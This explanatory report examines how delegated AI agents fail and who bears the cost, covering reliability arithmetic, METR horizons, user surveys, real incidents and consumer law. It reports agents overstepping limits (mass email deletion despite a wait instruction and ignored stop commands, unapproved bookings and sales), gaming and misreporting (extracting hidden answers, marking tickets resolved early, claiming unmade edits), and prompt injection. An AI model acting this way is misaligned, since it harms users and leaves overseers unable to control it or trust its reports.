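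*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes to limit an agent's permission to a single task, including its amounts, addresses and dates, and to show the user a dialog whenever the agent tries to exceed those limits. Under such a scheme, Robb might have allowed Muse to answer questions about the keyboard and accept offers above a certain price, but Muse would have needed his approval to send a message arranging a visit. The user would see fewer prompts, but the limits are hard to work out from an ordinary request, which usually leaves most of them unstated.

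Delaying an action makes it reversible for a while. If an email waits ten minutes in an outbox, the user can stop it without having to approve every message. Amazon similarly lets customers cancel its automatic orders within 24 hours. A delay suits tasks where nothing is lost by waiting, but it would be a poor choice for buying tickets to a popular concert, which might sell out before the order goes through.

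Both delay and undo depend on the user noticing in time. The earlier calculation assumed that undo always reduces the harm of an unwanted action to 5. If the user discovers only half of the unwanted actions in time to reverse them, the average harm is 47.5, and acting beats asking only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.958. That is little better than having no undo. An agent that offers undo therefore has to report what it has done quickly and plainly. Muse, by contrast, sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name before it told Robb what had happened.

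Undoing an action may also require someone else's cooperation. On another occasion, Benning's agent booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, although it had information about those plans. She had it cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed, but it could have refused. An agent should not count on a third party's cooperation when deciding whether to act.

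An agent can often avoid asking by doing less. Horvitz recommends that a system do a smaller part of the task correctly when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A modern agent can save an email as a draft, put a swimsuit in the basket without paying, or move a file to the Trash. The user gets most of the benefit, and a wrong guess does little harm.

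### Preferences and written rules

People also differ in how often they want an agent to ask, and the same person may want different things at different times. An agent could in principle learn these preferences from experience. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents do, using four simulated users with personalities based on characters from two American television comedies. The simulation covered four months of tasks. About a third of the users' preferences differed between work and private life, and each user changed five preferences after something went wrong. For example, a user might ask to approve a kind of message that the agent had once sent too early.

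The agents learned little, and those that searched a record of past conversations did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents that kept notes in a file did better, but they applied preferences where they did not belong, for example by using a work rule for a private matter. Four fictional characters can't show how much real users vary, but the results suggest that a user who has corrected an agent once should not assume it will behave differently next time.

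Stating the rule is more promising. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly in at least 97% of cases, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. However, these were short tests with clear rules, and an instruction can get lost in a longer task. In one such case, an agent deleted emails after its user had told it to wait for her approval.

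Users also have to think of the right rule, and they tend to do so after something has gone wrong. Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse accepted the rule. This would have prevented the visit, but the rule does not mention price, so Muse could still accept a low offer from a buyer who asks for the keyboard by post.

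## How delegated actions go wrong and whether users notice

Even a well-worded rule helps only if the agent follows it for the whole task. Moving the dentist appointment took four tool calls, but clearing out an inbox or organising a birthday party can take dozens or hundreds, and one bad call may spoil the result.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. If the task succeeds only when all n steps do, then:

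probability that the whole task succeeds = rⁿ

At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, an agent could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps. Users can easily misjudge an agent's reliability from a short trial. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, someone who tries it on three ten-step errands has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. They may then give it a 50-step task, which it will fail about two times in five.

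### Errors that come in groups

In practice, steps are rarely independent, and the formula can then be wrong in either direction.

The estimate that the agent completes 61% of its tasks is too pessimistic when errors cluster in a few of them. For example, a website might block the agent in 1% of tasks, so that every step in those tasks fails, while every step in all other tasks succeeds. The average step is still 99% reliable, but the agent completes 99% of its tasks.

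METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has published some evidence of such clustering. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

This pattern limits how much a second attempt can help. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every task, trying again after a failure would raise its success rate to 75%. Under METR's pattern, a second attempt raises it only to about 58%, assuming GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks. A user whose agent has failed twice at a booking is probably better off making it by hand.

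The formula is too optimistic if the agent becomes less reliable as the session goes on. It also leaves out how much damage an error does. If an agent picks the user's former dentist at the second step, the task has failed, but the agent may go on to write an email, read the reply and update the calendar without another mistake. Each of these steps makes the error harder to correct.

### Checking and recovery

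An agent that checks its work can do much better. If it checks every step and repairs 90% of its errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. If it repairs only half of its errors, the chance is 78%.

How many errors an agent finds when it checks its work depends on where it gets its information. It learns nothing new by rereading its own message, "Your appointment is now on Thursday", but it can discover that the edit failed by fetching the calendar entry again. The calendar doesn't show whether the dental practice has agreed to the change, so the agent also has to look for the practice's reply.

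An agent can also recover by starting again. If someone recognises every failure and the agent repeats the whole 50-step task once, the success rate rises from 61% to 84%. This works for a document that the agent can rewrite, but an agent that fails to move an appointment may already have sent two emails and given up the Tuesday slot. Checks and confirmation steps are therefore most useful just before an irreversible action.

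### Succeeding half the time and succeeding dependably

METR publishes a measure that shows how much a model's ability and dependability can differ. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. These lengths are human working times, and the agent usually finishes faster.

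METR estimated a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same model's 80% horizon is about four hours on the chart reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The gap was proportionally wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimates for it in December 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

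The 50% figure for Mythos Preview is very uncertain. Metavert gives a range of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66.

If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The ratio is a quarter or less for Mythos Preview and was under a tenth for Opus 4.5. So these models fail at some fairly short tasks while completing some long ones, and a user can't tell from a task's length alone that an agent will manage it.

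Many errands, such as paying rent, call for more than 80% reliability. Under the same assumption of constant risk, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the real figure could well be shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

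In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the critic Gary Marcus objected that a 50% standard does not address reliable performance at all. Answering a related question on its page, METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same of higher standards. Both can be right, because even if the 99% horizon is also doubling every few months, it may still be too short today for the task a user has in mind.

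### Software tasks and everyday tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can check the result. Moving a dentist appointment takes a person about five minutes, far less than any of these horizons, but the task depends on a receptionist's reply and on conditions the user never wrote down. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score much lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

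An agent can also pass an automatic check without doing the work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it and detected more cheating than for any public model evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and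 METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

Records from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. In earlier OpenAI data, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

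From such data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison with METR's estimates, which are in hours, is rough because an expert who knows the project may need a tenth of the time that METR's outside contractors would. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this difference alone to explain.

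Evidence on everyday computer use comes mainly from benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0, which tests models on tasks they carry out through a computer's screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures. Astra still missed more than a quarter of the marks and took roughly 40 minutes per task, too long for most users to sit and watch.

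OpenAI also tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI based the test on one security incident, and a shopping errand gives an agent different opportunities to go beyond what the user authorised.

Annica Benning, whose agent bought the unwanted swimsuit, told the Wall Street Journal that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time. If that is accurate, a person who delegates ten errands a week should expect about one to go wrong.

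### What users complain about

Benchmarks show how often agents fail at tasks that researchers chose. *Babysitting AI Agents* instead examines how agents disappoint their users, drawing on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. About 83,000 people wrote the posts between January 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and drafted a list of categories from these. They then used a language model to search larger samples for types of failure they had missed, which added six categories. Finally, the model labelled the whole collection, identifying 4,367 posts that described at least one failure and 6,623 failures in total.

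The final taxonomy has 23 categories of failure in seven groups. It covers only failures in how an agent handled a task, and excludes those in which the agent wasn't capable enough. For example, falsely claiming to have fixed a programming error counts as a failure, but being unable to fix it does not.

| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does (share of all failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), uses far more than the task warrants (9.1%), stops too early (4.5%) |
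| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%), departs from the agreed plan (11.5%), plans unnecessary work (1.8%), fails to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports what it did (10.3%), the state of files or systems (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its references (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Goes beyond the task (7.5%), takes a serious step without asking (4.2%), bypasses a security control (1.3%), asks needlessly (1.2%), exceeds its role (0.8%), gives other agents too much work or access (0.6%) |
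| Social conduct | 6.8% | Sounds too certain (3.6%), gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flatters or apologises too much (1.3%), overrates its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or systems that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meets the letter of a goal and misses its purpose |

In more than half of the failures, the agent wastes time and money or doesn't do as it was told. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Only one complaint in 40 is about leaks of private data, although these get more attention in the press.

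Some agents report actions they didn't take. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated that file. Agents can also wrongly deny having access to a tool, as when one told a user that it couldn't email anyone even though it was connected to Gmail.

In the last group, one agent was assigned to resolve customer support tickets quickly. It learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. This resembles the cheating METR found, except that here it hurt customers who were waiting for help.

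These shares don't measure how often delegated tasks fail. Posts that describe a failure make up 2.7% of the collection, but many people post to ask a question or share news rather than to report on a task. Few would write about an errand that went smoothly or a small annoyance. The communities mostly discuss programming or running models on one's own computer, and two of them supplied 57% of the posts. Wasted computing time may matter far less to someone who wants a chatbot to book a restaurant table.

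In a check against 95 posts that two researchers had labelled by hand, the labelling model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but on average it found only about two thirds of the failures in each category.

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while failures of stopping and resource use became more common. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so users give them larger tasks, which can waste more time and money. This is plausible, but the falling share doesn't prove that instruction failures became less frequent, because every other group's share would also fall if complaints about wasted resources doubled and everything else stayed the same.

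### Failures that users expect to miss

In July and August 2026 the same researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents often. About 45% were software engineers and 32% worked in research. Each participant read short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, covering five of the 23 categories. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

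Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their examples covered 14 categories. After participants saw the scenarios, every category in the study was recognised by at least one person. Nobody had mentioned flattery and excessive apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people asked about this category had experienced it. Surveys that only ask people what has gone wrong will therefore miss many failures.

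The number of participants who had seen each problem was also unrelated to its share of the complaints on Reddit. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, a problem that accounts for only 1.4% of the complaints. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent run on without progress. Only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. These figures count people who had ever seen each problem, so they don't show how often agents fail either.

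Participants tended to expect the worst failures to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between average severity and average ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Participants rated bypassing a security control most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. The least severe were misstating which tools the chatbot had, at 1.83, and asking needlessly, at 1.93. Participants also considered acting without permission and misreporting what the chatbot had done both serious and hard to notice.

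This correlation is between opinions, since nobody tested whether participants would catch the failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the ranking is rough. Participants may also have judged some failures to be serious because they didn't expect to notice them in time. Still, the result is consistent with what users can see, because flattery appears in the reply itself and nothing in an ordinary conversation shows that a security control has been disabled.

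Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible. The researchers point out that people generally give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. Another explanation is that people can report only the failures they noticed. Someone whose agent shared a private file without their knowledge would answer that it had never happened to them. The figure of 1 in 14 for exposed information may therefore be too low, and the survey doesn't show by how much.

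An agent's own report is a poor way to close this gap. The blogger Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends that products show evidence from outside the model, such as screenshots or a short replay of what the agent did. One participant had already stopped trusting the agent's summary and read the list of changed lines in the code instead.

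Changing the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, making up 36% of those proposed by people who had experienced a failure. People who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to change what the agent was allowed to do. Rewriting an instruction is quick, but it protects the user only while the instruction remains in the text the model receives.

### The inbox that was too long

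In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk anyway. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on and shut down its processes. By then, it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

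Yue attributes the problem to compaction, which she says was triggered by the size of the inbox. Every email the agent opens makes the session longer. When the session approaches the limit on how much text the model can process, the software compresses the earlier text, typically into a summary, and the model continues from the shorter version. If the summary includes the user's request to clean up her inbox but omits that she wants to approve each deletion, the model continues without that instruction.

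This account is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This is only weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because her question repeated the instruction. The model could have given the same answer whether or not the instruction had survived compaction. The agent also promised that this wouldn't happen again and said it had saved a rule to a file. The rule can help only if the software supplies that file to the model in later sessions and the model follows it.

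Yue had used the same method for weeks on a small test inbox and called her confidence in it a "rookie mistake". More short sessions like these could not have revealed the problem, because the small inbox never reached the model's context limit and so compaction never removed anything.

To guard against this, developers can have the software store the user's standing rules separately and add them back in full after each compaction. A safer option is to have the software hold every deletion until the user approves it, whatever text the model has received. A stop button should likewise end the program directly, because the model may fail to act on a typed "stop".

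Yue at least saw what was happening. If she had started the task before going to bed, she wouldn't have found out until the next morning, and then only if she noticed what was missing.

### Bank balances in the work chat

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a Nashville start-up, began using agents called Grok Bot, made by SpaceXAI, in August 2026. One, which he named "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts. Another, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. That autumn, a screenshot in a team chat showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. Mac learned of his agent's mistake from an employee. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident in an article carried by Mint.

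Mac said later that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names after an ambiguous instruction. SpaceXAI's team told him they had fixed the problem. It is unclear how information from the personal agent reached the work account, since Mac believed he had kept the two apart.

His bank access was read-only, which prevents an agent from moving money but doesn't limit what the agent does with the information it reads. Once it has read a balance, it can copy the number into any message it is able to send. Giving two agents different names doesn't separate their data unless the software enforces the separation.

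The same kind of confusion was much less harmful when Shalini Dinesh of Austin had Muse organise her son's thirteenth birthday party at a paintball venue. Muse wrote to the parents and found restaurants that took the guests' allergies into account, but it treated two invited children with the same first name as one. Dinesh checked the guest list and corrected the mistake. People refer to friends and chat groups by name, but names are often not unique, so an agent that acts on a name has to work out which person or group the user means.

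Dinesh could correct her list before it affected anyone, but Mac's colleagues had already seen his finances, and deleting the message would not undo that. A preview would have helped him only if it made clear who would see the message, for instance by listing the group's members as well as its name. A stricter rule, such as one that blocks any text taken from a bank account from going to a shared chat, would be more dependable. It would sometimes block a message the user wants to send, but that is easier to fix than a disclosure.

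These mistakes came to light partly by luck. One of Mac's employees spoke up, the shop emailed Benning, and Dinesh happened to check. Cases that nobody noticed don't appear in newspapers, so users probably find out less often than reported incidents suggest.

### Instructions from strangers

In a prompt injection, unlike the cases so far, someone may be trying to mislead the agent. The text that the agent mistakes for an instruction can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation, so an attacker doesn't need the user's password, only a way to put the text where the agent will read it.

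A language model receives an outsider's email in the same stream of text as the user's request and interprets both through the same process, whereas conventional software can often keep commands and data strictly apart. Developers can mark which text came from whom and train the model to obey only some of it, but the model still has to apply this distinction correctly each time.

Prompt injection is most likely to do damage when an agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out, a combination Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". An agent that answers a user's email needs all three. The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* has no category for prompt injection because it classifies what agents do, not why they do it. A successful attack would fall under exposed information or actions outside the task. The user might never learn that an outsider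 had caused it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem was unlikely ever to be completely solved, and compared it to scams and other deception on the web.

Partial defences are still worth having, but the chance that one fails grows with the number of malicious messages, just as the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. If a defence stops 99% of malicious messages and the agent reads 50 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%, assuming the attempts are independent. Attackers can raise that chance by testing different wordings and reusing the ones that work.

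For this reason, the safest limits are those that hold even if the model has been fooled. An agent that can read email but not send any cannot forward a bank statement by email, whatever a message tells it to do. But sending email is one of the main reasons for having the agent. A compromise is to let it send messages directly to people the user has already approved, which would cover the dental practice and most of a family's correspondence, and to hold messages to anyone else until the user has seen them.

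## Who is responsible for an action an assistant takes

Safeguards make costly mistakes rarer, but some will still happen, and someone has to bear the loss. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket for Friday 12 June, and the agent buys a non-refundable $300 ticket for Friday 19 June. The user discovers the mistake two days later in the airline's confirmation email.

Asking who is responsible for the $300 could mean asking who caused the loss, who should bear it, or whom the law binds. Who caused the loss is a question of fact. Who should bear it depends on fairness and on which rule would work best. Legal responsibility depends on contracts and statutes, which differ between countries. These questions can have different answers. A travel insurer may pay for a loss it did nothing to cause, and the law may hold a user to a purchase that the agent's maker should in fairness cover.

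### Four possible payers

The cause can be hard to establish. The model may have misread a clear date. The user may have typed "next Friday", which people use for two different days. Or the airline's calendar may have jumped forward a week when the page reloaded. Finding out requires a record of the request, the tool calls and the pages the agent received, and such records are often poor. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which executives found their mock company's records too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done. Vogel heads EqualAI, which ran the exercise and advises companies on such problems.

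| Possible payer | Reason to charge them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent the task and the means to pay | May have given a clear date and had no chance to catch the error |
| Agent's maker | Built the agent and decided when it checks with the user | Cannot always know what the user meant |
| Airline | Keeps the $300 and may be able to resell the seat | Sold what the order specified and never saw the user's request |
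| Card issuer | Can reverse some payments | Received a valid payment instruction for a ticket that the airline supplied |

The airline should pay if its own calendar changed the date. Otherwise the case for making it pay is weak. If airlines had to refund every ticket that an agent bought by mistake, a user whose plans had changed could get the money back by blaming the agent. The card issuer had even less to do with the error. Card disputes typically concern charges the customer never authorised, or goods that did not arrive or match their description. This ticket matches its description, and the user did authorise a ticket, though not this one. So in most versions of the example, either the user or the maker should pay.

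### The user delegated the purchase

The argument for making the user pay is that they chose to have a program act for them and would have kept the benefit if it had found a cheap fare. The airline received an order in the user's name and had no reason to doubt it. People who act through human assistants accept the same arrangement. A manager whose secretary books the wrong flight still owes the airline.

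A manager who delegates to a secretary has control and knowledge that a chatbot's user may lack. The manager chose the secretary, has watched them work and knows which mistakes they tend to make. The user can't inspect the model and may not know when the company replaces it. Even reading the agent's plan may not help, since most participants in an experiment by He and colleagues trusted the faulty plans. A secretary can also be held responsible for a mistake, but a program has no money and can't be sued. A user who has no claim against the program's maker would then have nobody to sue.

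This objection is stronger against blaming users than against making them pay, because people bear many losses they couldn't have foreseen. It also depends on the facts of the case, since a user who approved a page showing "19 June" in large type had enough control and knowledge to prevent the mistake.

Sometimes the case for holding the user responsible fails because the user never delegated the action. Vogel cites a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked Instinct only to find open dinner reservations. The agent booked a table, and Yeh was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

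### The maker built the agent

The maker can prevent the same mistake for every user at once, for example by having the agent repeat the date before it buys a ticket. It can also spread the cost. If an agent gets one ticket in 1,000 wrong, at an average loss of $300, the maker could cover all the losses for 30 cents per purchase. Without that cover, the affected user bears the whole loss. A company that has to pay for errors also has a stronger reason to reduce them.

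The maker can argue that the user chose the permissions. A user who turns off approval accepts more risk to save time. If the maker covers everyone's losses through a fee charged to all users, careful users help pay for the losses that careless users cause.

That reply holds only if the user understood the choice. Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" for his keyboard sale without realising that it covered accepting an offer. Even a user who understands the setting has agreed only to let the agent buy without asking. What it may buy still depends on the request, just as someone who lends a friend a card to buy a ticket for the 12th has not agreed to pay for one on the 19th.

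It therefore seems fairest that who pays should depend on the type of error. If the user gave a clear date and the agent made a purchase for a different one without showing it first, the maker should pay. If the user approved a clear preview of the wrong date, their claim is much weaker, unless the maker shows so many previews that people stop reading them. An ambiguous request for "next Friday" falls in between, because the user could have been clearer and the agent could have asked. Any such rule needs reliable records, or users and makers will disagree about what the request was. Vogel wants companies to settle before release who investigates an unauthorised action and how users get their money back.

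### When the chatbot belongs to the seller

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns information the chatbot gave rather than an action it took. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused him a partial refund.

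Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, treating it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five. He reasoned that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

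Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 of it in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

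Air Canada's chatbot acted for the seller, and Moffatt made the purchase. In the ticket example, the agent acted for the buyer and the airline's website gave the right information, so *Moffatt* gives the user no claim against the airline. The decision's reasoning might support a claim against the agent's maker, though more for what the agent said than for what it bought. If the agent wrongly reported "Your flight on 12 June is booked" and the user then paid for a hotel that night, the user would have relied on a false statement, much as Moffatt did. But the maker could point to terms of use that warn of errors. Air Canada tried a similar defence and failed because it never gave the tribunal the terms it relied on.

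According to Vogel, companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A user would still have to show that the company was at fault or had broken a promise.

British regulators take a similar view to Rivers on companies' own agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance on 9 March 2026 for businesses whose agents deal with customers. A business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) notes that companies risk fines of up to 10% of global turnover. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes finds it less clear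 who is responsible when an independent AI platform sends a shopper to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product.

### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States, the user probably could not invalidate the contract by arguing that no human at either end agreed to 19 June. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so it includes a simple ordering system as well as a language model.

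The same act lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received and not have benefited from it. This rule would help someone who typed 11 tickets instead of 1 on a site with no review page. It fits the case of the wrong date poorly, because the user's own agent made the error, and an airline site that shows a summary before payment has probably given that agent a chance to correct the date.

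The European Commission proposed more specific rules on 11 November 2026. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) summarises Article 26 of the proposal, which covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price limit. They could change this choice at any time. Before they confirm a contract, the agent would have to show them the key information.

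The explanatory text adds that people keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent act with full autonomy. They might still not recover the $300, because the EU's usual right to withdraw from an online purchase does not cover plane tickets. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the rules, which would not apply until a year after they enter into force.

### Whether a user can send an agent into a shop

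Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling means that an agent that enters customers' accounts against the website operator's wishes may break the law even if the customers gave permission.

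The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the wording of the anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant is a tool, not a person, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. He also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for assisting Perplexity.

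The court found that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whether the access was authorised. It did not rule that a user's permission entitles an agent to use any online shop. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service. The ruling does not address who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

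Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to its contracts. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, with a popup stating that access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions to which "our customers have agreed" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. On 1 December a judge removed some of the new claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

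The reasoning that helped Perplexity could work against its users. If the user is the one who enters the shop, the user is presumably also the one who breaks the shop's terms by bringing an agent.

### What a Muse user in Britain could claim

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions with the regulator, according to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The amended terms require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, but also state that its output can be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED.

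A promise to take care is weaker than a promise to get the right ticket, because the user would probably have to show that Meta was careless. One wrong date does not prove that, since even a carefully built agent will sometimes make mistakes. If Muse's approval request showed 19 June and the user tapped yes, Meta could also argue that the mistake was the user's.

British credit card customers have extra protection, known as Section 75, for purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. Which? has said it is not yet known whether Section 75 or the card networks' own refund procedure covers purchases made through an AI platform. Even if Section 75 applies, it may not help with the ticket. It makes the card company share liability when a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents what it sells, and the airline did neither.

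Another payment method limits the loss in advance. Shortly before Muse arrived, an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's in a trial supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. The agent never received the customer's account details, and its mandate from Lloyds Bank capped its spending per transaction and per month. Such a cap would stop an agent from buying a first-class ticket by mistake, but not from buying a $300 ticket for the wrong Friday.

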